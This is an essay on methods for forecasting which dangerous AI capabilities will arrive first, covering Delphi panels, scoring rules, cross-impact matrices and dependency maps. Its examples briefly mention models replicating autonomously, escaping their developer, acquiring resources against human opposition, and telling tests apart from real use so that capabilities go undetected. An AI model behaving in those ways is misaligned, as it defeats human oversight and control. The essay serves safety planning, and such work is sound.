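# Forecasting the Order in Which Risk-Relevant AI Capabilities Will Appear

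## What is a forecast of order, and how is it scored?

An order forecast is a statement, best given as a probability, that one event will happen before another. In AI safety, the events are the arrivals of risk-relevant capabilities, which are things an AI system can do that could enable large-scale harm or loss of human control. Most published AI forecasts give dates. Forecasting the order is a separate problem that requires different calculations, and a forecaster can be badly wrong about the dates and still right about the order.

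Five capabilities recur in the safety policies of AI developers. AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. It matters because faster research brings the other capabilities sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automated AI research alone could make the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Autonomous replication means an AI system obtaining resources, running copies of itself and keeping them going without human help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such a system could go on improving itself for months or years after escaping its developer. Persuasion, the ability to change what people believe and do, could be used to run influence campaigns or interfere in elections. Hacking matters because a model that finds and exploits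 software flaws lets small groups carry out attacks on critical systems that used to require a skilled team. Help with biological or chemical weapons could put mass killing within reach of people with only basic scientific training.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups all five under "dangerous capabilities". On average, the experts gave such capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The survey used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would affect warfare. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own answers. Anonymity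 keeps a famous name from swaying the panel, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently. Agreement at the end doesn't guarantee that the panel is right.

Order matters because safeguards are slow to build. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation, and a developer that cannot build everything at once has to choose what to build first. Order also matters because some capabilities speed up or enable others. Google DeepMind reasons in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power and a model that could fully automate AI research could soon reach capabilities far beyond the framework's other thresholds. The company therefore recommends much stronger protection against theft for such a model than for one that helps with hacking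 or weapons. Developers may have less time to prepare for the other four capabilities if research automation arrives first than if it arrives last, after the others have come at closer to the ordinary pace of research.

### Date, order and gap

A forecaster can ask when a capability will arrive, which of two will arrive first, or how long the gap between them will be, and an answer to one of these questions need not answer the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes a large survey in which AI researchers dated two milestones. The first was machines that outperform humans at every task. The second was the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for the first milestone moved from 2060 to 2047,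 and the median for the second moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between them fell from 104 years to 69, but their order stayed the same.

It would have been strange if the order had changed, since employers can't deploy machines that don't exist. These are also opinions about events rather than the events themselves, but they show that an order can hold while the dates and the gap between the events shift by decades. The gap therefore needs its own forecast, because someone who needs two years to build a safeguard gains little from knowing the right order if the second capability follows the first by three weeks.

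### What counts as arrival

A forecast of order has a clear meaning only if the forecaster sets a capability threshold for each event. This is a stated test or level at which the capability counts as having arrived. To set its thresholds, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

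Capabilities improve gradually, so one name can cover several widely separated thresholds. AI research automation is the clearest example. Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds, and a company crosses the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Anthropic's higher threshold requires either that its models be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or that AI progress double in pace for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, they would have to bring an 81-fold gain.

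Help with weapons can be divided in the same way. Anthropic has one threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapons. It has another for models that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new kind.

The forecast "help with weapons will arrive before AI research automation" could easily come true under one pair of criteria and fail under another. Under Anthropic's lower weapons threshold and its research threshold, it means that a model will coach a science graduate before any model can replace a whole research staff. Under the higher weapons threshold and the layoff test, it means that a model will match a world-leading weapons specialist before AI agents become as valuable as half a company's engineers.

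Two of the five capabilities, persuasion and autonomous replication, have no settled threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI considers its approach exploratory. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but also calls it exploratory. OpenAI's framework has no separate scale for autonomous replication. The closest match is an example in the top tier for loss of control, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. Any forecast that places persuasion or replication in an order will therefore be hard to score.

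Thresholds also change. OpenAI tracked persuasion and model autonomy in its first framework, but its later *Preparedness Framework* lists only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anyone who had forecast "hacking before persuasion" on the first scale would no longer have been able to score the forecast. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its framework again, with its Astra model close to the top threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold. Forecasters can deal with such changes by writing the version of the threshold into the forecast, naming who will judge it, and agreeing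 in advance what happens if the judge withdraws the test.

Even with a fixed threshold, the date a capability is recorded can differ from the date it arrives. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. This is prudent for safety, but it distorts a record of order by making some arrivals look early, especially in fields where a capability is hard to rule out. Capabilities can also be recorded late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

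The test used to measure a capability can also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the scores of seven models on an older and a newer version of the same test. The test comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. On Costa's fitted line, when the time horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. The date on which the same models reach a threshold stated in hours can therefore depend on which version is used.

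### Why two dates do not give an order

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave capability A a median arrival date of 2028 and capability B a median of 2030, each with a standard deviation of three years. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, A has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 2025 and 2031, and B between 2027 and 2033. These six-year ranges overlap by four years. How likely is A to come first?

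The forecast as stated does not contain the answer. What decides it is the gap, B's date minus A's. The gap has a mean of two years, but its spread depends on the correlation between the dates, written ρ, which measures how far the two tend to be early or late together. The variance of the gap (the square of its standard deviation) is 9 + 9 − 2 × ρ × 9, or 18(1 − ρ), and so

P(A first) = Φ( 2 / √(18(1 − ρ)) )

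where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability.

| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that A comes first | Middle 90% of the range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.2 years | 68% | −5.0 to 9.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 75% | −2.9 to 6.9 years |
| 0.9 | 1.3 years | 93% | −0.2 to 4.2 years |

Every row uses the same two date forecasts. Changing only the link between them raises the forecaster's odds on the order from just over two to one to more than thirteen to one.

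This is because each date combines a delay shared by both capabilities with a delay specific to one. At a correlation of 0.9, the shared delay has a standard deviation of about 2.8 years and moves both dates together, while each specific delay has a standard deviation of a little under one year. Subtracting one date from the other cancels the shared delay, leaving the two-year head start and the specific delays, which are seldom large enough to reverse the order. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure which capability will appear first while being unsure by years when either will appear.

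Computing power is the obvious candidate for the shared part. Grey and Segerie argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that the trends that make models better at writing code may also enable them to manipulate people or replicate themselves. On that view, a shortage of chips or electricity would delay all five capabilities, and a surge of investment would bring them forward.

However, a higher correlation makes the forecaster more confident in whichever order the medians imply, even if that order is wrong. If the medians are equal, the chance stays at 50% for any correlation short of perfect. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged", good at some hard tasks and poor at some simpler ones, which suggests that capabilities also have private deviations of some size. Two capabilities that competed for the same researchers could even have a negative correlation, and at −0.5 the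 chance in the example falls to 65%.

There is little data for estimating the correlation. Of the 62 AI systems in his audit, Costa found only seven with both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. That is a small sample for judging how closely computing power drives even one capability, let alone whether it drives five together. Until someone produces better data, a correlation of 0.9 is an assumption.

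### Keeping score

The simplest score for an order is pairwise concordance, the share of pairs of events that the forecast puts in the right order. Suppose a forecaster predicts the order A, B, C, D, and the events happen in the order A, C, D, B. Four events make six pairs. The forecaster correctly put A before B, C and D, and C before D, but wrongly put B before C and D. The score is four out of six, or 67%. Guessing scores about 50% on average, and a perfectly reversed order scores zero. In general, n events make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the five capabilities make ten.

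Concordance ignores how confident the forecaster was and how far apart the two events were. A pair that the forecaster got wrong by a week counts as much as one wrong by a decade. Where forecasters have given probabilities, the Brier score is a better measure. It squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the predicted order held, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The forecaster who put 93% on A coming first scores 0.005 if A does and 0.86 if it does not. At 68%, the scores are 0.10 and 0.46. At 50%, the score is 0.25 either way.

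Many of the events that matter have not happened yet, but a forecast can still be partly scored. If the four events in the example are scored after A and C have arrived but before D and B have, then B and D both count as later than A and C, even if they never arrive. That settles five of the six pairs, and the forecaster has four of them right, or 80%. Leaving out B and D entirely would leave only the pair A and C, for a score of 100%. The pair B and D stays open and should count neither for nor against the forecaster until one of the two arrives. Statisticians call events in this position censored, and medical researchers handle patients who are still alive at the end of a trial in much the same way. Scores on a partly finished list are provisional, and this one falls to 67% when D arrives before B.

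A final error is to treat each pair as a separate test. In the example, the forecaster made one mistake, placing B too early, and got two pairs wrong as a result. Correct pairs are linked too, because anyone who correctly puts A before B and B before C must also get A before C right. Four events can happen in 24 different orders, so a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all six pairs right, while six independent coin tosses would all be right only 1 time in 64. For five capabilities, which form ten pairs, the chances are 1 in 120 and 1 in 1,024. A perfect score on a short list is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than the same number of correct independent predictions would be.

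The record of what happened can have the same weakness. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from a single METR testing programme. He calculated that the whole set had about as much variety as 1.85 equally represented sources. If that programme overstates performance on one kind of task, every pair that relies on it will be biased in the same direction.

Delphi panels traditionally dated events one at a time, which leaves out how the events are related, the information the worked example needed most. Three families of method are meant to supply it. A cross-impact matrix is a table of judgements about how each event, if it happens, changes the probability of each other event. A dependency map is a diagram of which advances need which others first. An event that must happen before another can is called a necessary predecessor, and it fixes part of the order. Precedence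 reasoning infers what comes next from what has come first before, or from which tasks are easier.

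## How does a cross-impact matrix work, and has it predicted anything?

A cross-impact matrix has a row and a column for every event. For example, the cell in the row for AI research automation and the column for autonomous replication holds an expert's estimate of the probability of replication if research automation happens. A computer then combines the entries. The standard method produces probabilities rather than an order, but a forecaster can derive an order by adding time to the same judgements.

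Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966, two years after running a large Delphi survey on future technology for RAND. Gordon (1994) writes in *Cross-Impact Method* that it began with the question of whether forecasts could be based on people's perceptions of how future events might interact. Their first version was a game called Future, and Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical gave away thousands of copies as promotional gifts. Each card described an event and gave its probability. A player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how much to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, much as a government might fund research. In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward turned the game into a computer program that ran it many times and counted how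 often each event occurred.

### Gordon's procedure

Gordon's 1994 procedure starts with a list of events. Researchers usually draw it up from published work and interviews, then merge, drop and reword entries. Any influence they leave off the list cannot affect the result. But each extra event adds many judgements, because n events have n² − n possible effects on one another. Five events need 20 judgements, ten need 90 and forty need 1,560. Most studies use 10 to 40 events, and Gordon concedes that the experts may well tire before they finish.

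Experts then estimate the probability that each event will occur by some future year. They may judge each event as if none of the others will happen, and let the calculation add the others' influence. Or they may take the other events into account themselves, in which case the calculation mainly checks whether their beliefs are consistent. Mixing the two approaches leads to double counting. If an expert gives autonomous replication a 50% chance partly because research automation will probably speed it up, a program that adds the effect of research automation again will overestimate the probability of replication.

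To fill in the matrix, the experts go through every pair and state what the probability of one event becomes if the other occurs. Where the initial probabilities already take the other events into account, arithmetic limits the possible answers. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.50 and another 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, the first event happens in 50 and the second in 60. That makes 110 in all, so both must happen in at least 10 futures, and they can both happen in at most 50. Among the 60 futures that contain the second event, the first therefore happens in somewhere between 10 and 50, which is a probability between 0.17 and 0.83. In general,

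(P1 − 1 + P2) / P2 ≤ P(1 given 2) ≤ P1 / P2

where P1 and P2 are the initial probabilities. A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1.

Suppose a panel gives replication a 50% chance and research automation a 60% chance, but also says that research automation would make replication 95% likely. These three numbers are inconsistent. If the panel stands by the 95% and the 60%, it has to raise its figure for replication to at least 57%. If it keeps the 50% and the 60% instead, the conditional probability can be at most about 83%. At that upper limit, every future that contains replication also contains research automation. This does not show that research automation must come first, because the probabilities cover only whether each event occurs by the final year.

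Gordon combines several effects by converting probabilities to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. One of his illustrative events has a probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.60 if a second event occurs. The second event therefore multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5, from 0.33 to 1.5. If something else has already raised the first event's probability to 0.50, where the odds are 1, the second event raises the odds to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. Working in odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1, no matter how many effects are combined.

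The program also needs a multiplier for when the second event doesn't happen, which it can calculate from the numbers it already has. The second event has a probability of 0.40, and the first has a probability of 0.60 if the second happens, so futures containing both account for 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24, of the first event's 0.25. That leaves only 0.01 for futures without the second event, which have a total probability of 0.60. An expert who supplied these three moderate numbers has therefore implied that the first event has less than a 2% chance without the second. Many experts would be surprised by this, and Gordon counts such discoveries among the main benefits of the exercise.

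Once the matrix is complete, the program starts a run by picking an event at random and drawing a random number to decide whether it happens. It multiplies the odds of the remaining events accordingly, then picks another, and the run ends when every event has been decided. After many runs, an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it occurred. Schindler's 1979 US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, reports that a researcher named Johnson found that average results settled within about 50 runs. More runs reduce random variation but don't correct bad judgements in the matrix.

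### Why the output is not an order

The program decides the events one after another in a random order, which does not represent their order in time. Over many runs, each event is decided before any other given event half the time, whatever the experts believe. Reading this order as a forecast would mean giving each event in a pair a 50% chance of coming first.

The shuffle also weakens the effects the experts wrote down. Gordon works through an example with five developments in the chemical industry by 2000, and tests what happens if government intervention in innovation is certain to increase.

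| Development | Starting probability | Judged probability if intervention increases | Halfway between the two | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Computers do much of chemical research | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

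Every result lies about halfway between the starting probability and the judged one, which is what random order would produce. In half the runs, the program determines the outcome of the other development before that of government intervention, so intervention cannot affect it. The 0.40 in the matrix comes out as 0.29 because the program is equally likely to place intervention before or after the decline in returns. Gordon's other test, in which computers are certain to take over much of chemical research, fits the same pattern to within 0.01.

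Researchers noticed early that sequence was a problem. Amara's *A Note on Cross-impact Analysis* (1972) proposed a calculus for events whose effects depend on the order in which they occur.

### Time lags and predecessors in the 1968 program

Gordon and Hayward's original program paid more attention to time than the later standard procedure. According to Schindler, they described each link by its direction (whether one event makes the other more or less likely), its strength and its time lag. When event m occurred, the program changed the probability P of another event to

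P′ = P + kS((t − tm)/t)P(1 − P)

Here k is +1 if m makes the event more likely and −1 if it makes it less likely, and S is the strength of that effect, between 0 and 1. The forecast covers t years, and m happens in year tm. The time term gives m a larger effect the earlier it happens. For example, if k is +1 and S is 1 in a ten-year forecast, a probability of 0.20 rises to 0.36 if m happens at once and to 0.28 if it happens in year 5, but doesn't change if it happens in year 10.

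The last term, P(1 − P), keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also limits how much one event can raise another's probability. Selwyn Enzer, an early critic, objected that even the strongest possible effect could raise a probability of 20% only to 36%. The formula therefore cannot represent a breakthrough that makes a remote possibility likely. Enzer's replacement adjusted the odds instead, as Gordon's 1994 procedure does. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises the same event's probability from 20% to 83%.

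Gordon and Hayward chose their formula partly for convenience and were not strongly attached to it. They also admitted that they oversimplified by assuming that an event has no effect if it fails to happen. For example, if research automation has not arrived in ten years, forecasters should presumably lower their expectations of whatever depends on it.

Gordon and Hayward entered a code alongside each effect: 0 if the order of the two events didn't matter, 1 if one was likely to precede the other, and 2 if it had to. The program then determined the outcomes of necessary predecessors before those of the events that needed them. This put some order into the runs, but only the order Gordon and Hayward had entered. If such a program gets a coded pair right, the matrix has added nothing, because someone already knew that one development needed the other.

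### When "given A" means "A came first"

In ordinary probability theory, the chance that A and B both happen is the same whichever way round one calculates it:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

"Given A" means only that A happens by the final year, whether before or after B. Mitchell and Tydeman, who published their own version of the method in 1978, pointed out that people asked for the probability of B given A tend to answer as if A had come first. The two sides of the equation then describe different situations, one in which A came first and one in which B did, and they are generally equal only if the events are independent or by coincidence.

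The estimates in Gordon's chemical example give two different values for the chance that two events both happen. The starting probabilities are 25% for computers doing much of chemical research and 20% for declining returns on conventional research. If computers do much of the research, the chance of declining returns falls to 5%. If returns decline, the chance of computers doing much of the research rises to 50%. The chance of both is 0.25 × 0.05, or about 1%, when calculated from the first pair of estimates, and 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, when calculated from the second.

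These figures contradict each other as ordinary conditional probabilities, but they make sense if the order of events matters. Poor returns would push companies towards computers, while computers that arrived early would keep returns from declining. All twenty judgements in the example pass Gordon's limits despite the contradiction, because the limits check each judgement against the starting probabilities but do not compare it with the judgement for the reverse direction.

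Mitchell and Tydeman's remedy, as Schindler describes it, was to ask experts about sequence. They divided the possibilities for each pair of events into eight ordered outcomes, such as A happening and then B, or B happening and A then failing to happen. Experts estimated the probability of B if A came first, the probability of A if B came first, and how often A would come first in futures where both happened. The last estimate is a forecast of order, conditional on both events occurring. However, Mitchell and Tydeman then merged the eight outcomes back into ordinary conditional probabilities, which removed the order. They had used it only to make the probabilities consistent and did not treat it as a result.

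### Getting an order from yearly rates

A matrix can produce an order if its entries are rates of arrival instead of probabilities by a final year. Suppose, with invented figures, that research automation has a constant yearly rate of 0.3 and replication a rate of 0.2. The mean wait is 1 divided by the rate, so about 3.3 years for research automation and 5 for replication. The chance that research automation comes first is its share of the combined rate:

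0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60

If the arrival of research automation triples replication's rate, from 0.2 to 0.6, the mean wait for replication after that point falls from 5 years to 1.7. The probability that research automation comes first is still 0.60, because the rate changes only after research automation has arrived first. However strong the effect of one event on another is, it can change the time between them but not which comes first.

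In the same figures, research automation is more likely than replication to come first, even though it is less likely to arrive within five years (78% against 82%). Replication has the higher five-year probability because it so often follows soon after research automation. Gordon and Hayward ranked their events by final probability in 1968 and treated the ranking as one possible sequence. Doing that here would put replication first, which is the less likely order.

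An expert who understood this invented world perfectly could still fail Gordon's consistency test. Suppose a researcher asks for the probability of research automation within the five years, given replication, and the expert takes "given replication" to mean that replication came first. The correct answer is then 62%, but the minimum under Gordon's limits, calculated from the 78% and 82%, is 73%, so the researcher would ask the expert to change an accurate answer. The example also illustrates Mitchell and Tydeman's point. If every answer is correct on the "came first" reading, the two sides of the usual equation give different probabilities that both capabilities arrive, 64% and 51%, while the true probability is 68%.

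What can change the order is a third event. Add hacking, with a rate of 0.5, and suppose that its arrival raises replication's rate from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps because a model that can break into computers can also find somewhere to run its copies. The three rates add up to 1.0, so research automation is the first of the three to arrive with a probability of 0.3, and hacking with a probability of 0.5. If hacking comes first, research automation has only a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 27%, chance of arriving before replication. Altogether, the chance that research automation precedes replication is

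0.3 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.44

Replication is now the favourite, although nobody has revised a judgement about how research automation and replication affect each other.

In a matrix for all five capabilities, 8 of the 20 effects therefore have no bearing on whether research automation precedes replication. Two are the effects of research automation and replication on each other. The other six are their effects on hacking, persuasion and help with weapons, and these effects begin too late to matter. A panel interested only in this pair should spend its time on the remaining 12, the effects of hacking, persuasion and help with weapons on the pair and on one another.

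All this treats a capability's arrival as a single moment, but research automation comes by degrees, and partial automation may speed up replication well before models can replace a whole research staff. So a forecaster can list partial automation as a separate event, which can then change the order just as hacking did.

Forecasters also have to decide whether hacking speeds up replication or only tends to arrive in the same circumstances. A surge in computing power that brings hacking early may be about to bring research automation early too. If hacking's arrival is a sign that both remaining rates have quadrupled, replication's to 0.8 and research automation's to 1.2, the probability that research automation comes before replication returns to 0.60. Enzer and Alter complained that early cross-impact studies collected judgements in a way that blurred correlation and causation. In this example,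 confusing the two would be enough to make a forecaster wrong about which capability is more likely to come first.

Gordon recommends changing one doubtful judgement at a time and running the matrix again, so that experts can focus on the judgements that most affect the answer. If hacking raised replication's rate only to 0.4, the chance that research automation comes first would be 51%. At a rate of 1.6, it would be 38%. Even if hacking brought replication instantly, the chance would be at least 30%, because research automation has a 30% chance of arriving before both hacking and replication. Nobody has measured hacking's effect on replication, and which capability is most likely to come first depends on it, but this fourfold difference in the rate changes research automation's chance by only 13 percentage points.

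### Later variants

Duperrin and Godet's SMIC, introduced in France in 1974, doesn't use random runs. Experts estimate the probability of each event, its probability if each other event happens, and its probability if each other event does not. The program then considers every combination of events that could have happened by the final year and looks for a set of probabilities for those combinations that best fits the experts' answers. With five capabilities, there are 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and the one in which all five have arrived includes all 120 orders in which they could arrive. SMIC can therefore estimate the probability that all five arrive by 2030, but not the order in which they will arrive.

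Cross-impact balances, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, do not use probabilities. Experts rate how strongly one factor promotes or hinders another on a simple scale, and the calculation identifies combinations that are consistent with one another. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, note that such methods are easy to use and suit early exploration, but that their results cannot be used to calculate risk. These methods also cannot give the probability that capabilities will appear in a particular order. A combination in which research automation, hacking and replication support one another might be a stable picture of 2030 without showing which of them appeared first.

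Roponen and Salo's own method returns to probability, with each entry a multiplier for how many times more likely one outcome becomes when another is known to occur. Because real judgements seldom agree perfectly, the program solves a series of optimisation problems to find probabilities for whole scenarios, and the same inputs always give the same result. They tried it on the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. As they point out, the multiplier contains no information about order, and an event can raise the probability of another that happened earlier. The multiplier is also symmetrical. If learning that hacking has arrived makes replication twice as likely, learning that replication has arrived must make hacking twice as likely, so the number does not show which one speeds up the other.

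Still, their method allows factors with more than two outcomes, and a factor can be when an event occurs. A panel could ask whether each capability will arrive before 2028, between 2028 and 2030, or later. Five capabilities with three periods each make 243 combinations. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which capability A arrives in an earlier period than capability B would give the chance of that order. Pairs that fall in the same period would stay unordered. Shorter periods would leave fewer such pairs, but the experts would have to make more judgements.

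Panula-Ontto, in *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*, calls cross-impact analysis a "slightly aged toolset" and proposes successors that borrow from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use probabilities to describe how variables depend on one another. Turoff and Bañuls (2011) describe a variant for emergency planning that produces plausible snapshots of the future. Like a SMIC combination, each snapshot shows what has happened by a given time but not in what order.

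### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

Schindler describes two cases on which Gordon and Hayward tried their 1968 program. One was historical, the decision to deploy Minuteman, the American land-based nuclear missile. They drew the list of events from published work, interviews and their own opinions, and supplied all the estimates themselves. The missile was already in service by then, and people who know how something turned out can hardly give the probabilities they would have given beforehand. The case shows that the program could handle a real set of events, but it is not evidence that the program could predict them.

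The other case was about the future of transport. The other events raised the probability of fast underground trains more than that of any other kind of transport on the list. This can't be scored as a forecast, because a rise in probability is consistent with such trains appearing or not, and it gives neither a date nor a place in an order.

No known study has scored cross-impact forecasts, of order or of anything else, against what later happened. Godet described a 1974 study of events that could affect air traffic at Paris up to 1990, and the CIA used the method to analyse the future of Rhodesia. Both periods ended long ago, so there is material for such a test. Schindler's demonstration cannot be checked this way because it used an invented crisis in South Asia.

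Broader studies of forecasting accuracy don't supply the missing evidence on cross-impact analysis. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and see whether some methods did better than others, which is the kind of comparison that cross-impact analysis needs. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, but this may not apply to the matrix, which does quantitative arithmetic on opinions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* reports that there is little evidence that foresight methods in general are effective, and that the field has shown little interest in finding out. It treats this as a reason for caution and more research into the methods, not for abandoning them.

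Researchers could test fairly easily whether the adjustment improves forecasts by scoring the experts' initial and adjusted probabilities for the same events against the outcomes. To test forecasts of order, they could compare how often a time-based matrix and the experts' separate date forecasts put pairs of events in the right order. They would need many matrices, since the pairs within one list are not independent.

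### Can people judge conditional probabilities?

The method has no record of forecasts, so the case for it depends on its inputs. It assumes that people can judge how one event would affect another better than they can judge the probability of an event outright. This is reasonable enough, since someone who estimates the overall chance of autonomous replication has to average over every possible future of hacking, research automation and other developments, while a conditional question specifies how one of these turns out. But Gordon himself calls the assumption "unproved", and in 1994 he was still asking for research into whether such judgements are easier or more accurate.

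The existing findings are mixed. Mitchell and Tydeman reported from studies then in progress that participants were often confused about what a conditional question meant, and also read it as a question about sequence. This is more serious than ordinary error because, if half a panel answers one question and half answers another, the average of their replies is not an answer to either. Roponen and Salo cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at supplying numbers. This favours asking how many times more likely something becomes, but it does not show that the multipliers people give for unprecedented technologies are accurate.

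Schindler also draws on a review by Fischer and colleagues, who found that unaided human judgement in complex decisions is often less accurate than a formal procedure. This supports using a computer to combine the experts' estimates. The reviewers also favoured having experts estimate alone, discuss their estimates face to face, and then estimate alone again, rather than exchange views anonymously as in a Delphi survey. Discussion would at least give members of a cross-impact panel a chance to discover that they had understood the question differently.

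Even if every judgement about a pair is good, a cross-impact matrix can miss the effects of combinations, because it has no cells for them. Hacking ability alone might do little to help a model replicate, and so might the ability to automate research, but a model with both could replicate easily. Gordon acknowledges this problem, but adding triplets would require many more questions. For five capabilities, asking how each pair would affect each remaining capability would add 30 judgements to the original 20.

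### Is the method worth using without a record?

Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, concluded that these problems ruled the method out as a quantitative technique in its then-current form. They observed that if experts give conditional probabilities in the ordinary sense, half of the matrix can be calculated from the other half, so half of the questions are unnecessary. Neither that calculation nor the usual checks apply if the experts instead take the condition to mean that the other event came first. Later methods have dealt with some of the mathematical objections, but a researcher still cannot use the mathematics to determine which question the experts had in mind.

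Jackson and Lawton still recommended the matrix for promoting discussion, and thought that some results could serve as a rough guide. Gordon's defence is similar. He holds that breaking a forecast into parts is usually illuminating, and that an impossible or surprising result forces people to re-examine their beliefs. Whether or not the matrix predicts anything, a panel learns something when it finds that its estimates imply a 2% chance where it would have said 20%.

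The defence is sound, but consistency is only weak evidence that a person's beliefs are true. A panel's views could be perfectly consistent and still put every pair of capabilities in the wrong order. Corrections can also introduce errors. Enzer had the computer move impossible answers to the nearest permitted value, which in the invented example above would have replaced a correct 62% with an incorrect 73%.

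A cross-impact matrix should also be compared with a simpler method, in which a panel says which capability in each of the ten pairs will come first. The matrix needs five initial probabilities and twenty conditional ones, and in its standard form it doesn't produce an order. Until someone shows that it produces better forecasts, the best reason to use it is to find third events, like hacking in the example, that a panel comparing two capabilities directly might overlook.

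## What can maps of dependencies say about which capabilities come first?

A dependency map is a diagram of which advances must come before others, information that Gordon and Hayward had to type into their cross-impact program by hand. Each node is an advance, and each arrow runs from an advance to something that depends on it. Where no arrow settles which of two advances comes first, a forecaster can estimate when the earliest advances will arrive and work out what that implies for the later ones.

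An arrow from A to B in a dependency map can mean at least three things, each with different implications for order. If A is necessary for B, B cannot arrive before A. If A is enough to produce B on its own, B cannot arrive after A, although it might arrive earlier by another route. If A only helps produce B, either can come first. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems built from many parts, uses arrows in the second sense, so reading them as necessary conditions would reverse the implied order.

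With that meaning, two arrows into B show that either predecessor is enough. According to the paper, such a map can show that B needs both only if someone adds an artificial node for the combination. Engineers have long avoided this problem with fault trees, which mark each junction as "all of these" or "any of these". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to show which combinations of events could lead to disaster if AI became significantly more intelligent than humans.

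### Waiting for all of them, or for any of them

An advance that needs all its predecessors has to wait for the latest of them. An advance with several alternative routes waits only for the earliest. Suppose each predecessor arrives at a time spread evenly over the next four years, independently of the others, and the advance follows as soon as its requirements are met. Two arrival times scattered over four years divide them into three stretches that average a third of the total each, or 1.3 years. The first predecessor therefore arrives after 1.3 years on average and the second after 2.7. In general, with n predecessors,

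average wait for all = 4n/(n + 1)

average wait for any = 4/(n + 1)

The last column of the table compares each case with a rival advance that needs one predecessor of its own.

| What the advance needs | Average wait | Chance that it arrives before the rival |
|---|---|---|
| One predecessor | 2.0 years | 50% |
| Both of two | 2.7 years | 33% |
| All of four | 3.2 years | 20% |
| Either of two | 1.3 years | 67% |
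| Both of two, or a third alone | 1.7 years | 58% |

Now suppose a forecaster's map gives capability A one predecessor and capability B two. The forecaster predicts that A will come first and puts the chance at 67%. Everything on the map is correct, but the forecaster has overlooked a third advance that could produce B on its own. With that advance included, B's average wait is 1.7 years, which is shorter than A's. A's chance of coming first is only 42%, so the forecaster predicted the less likely order.

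Omitting a route to a capability from a dependency map can only make the predicted date too late, while omitting a requirement has the opposite effect. Missing a route is worse for anyone preparing safeguards, and it is probably also the easier mistake to make, because experts can list what current methods lack but struggle to list methods nobody has tried.

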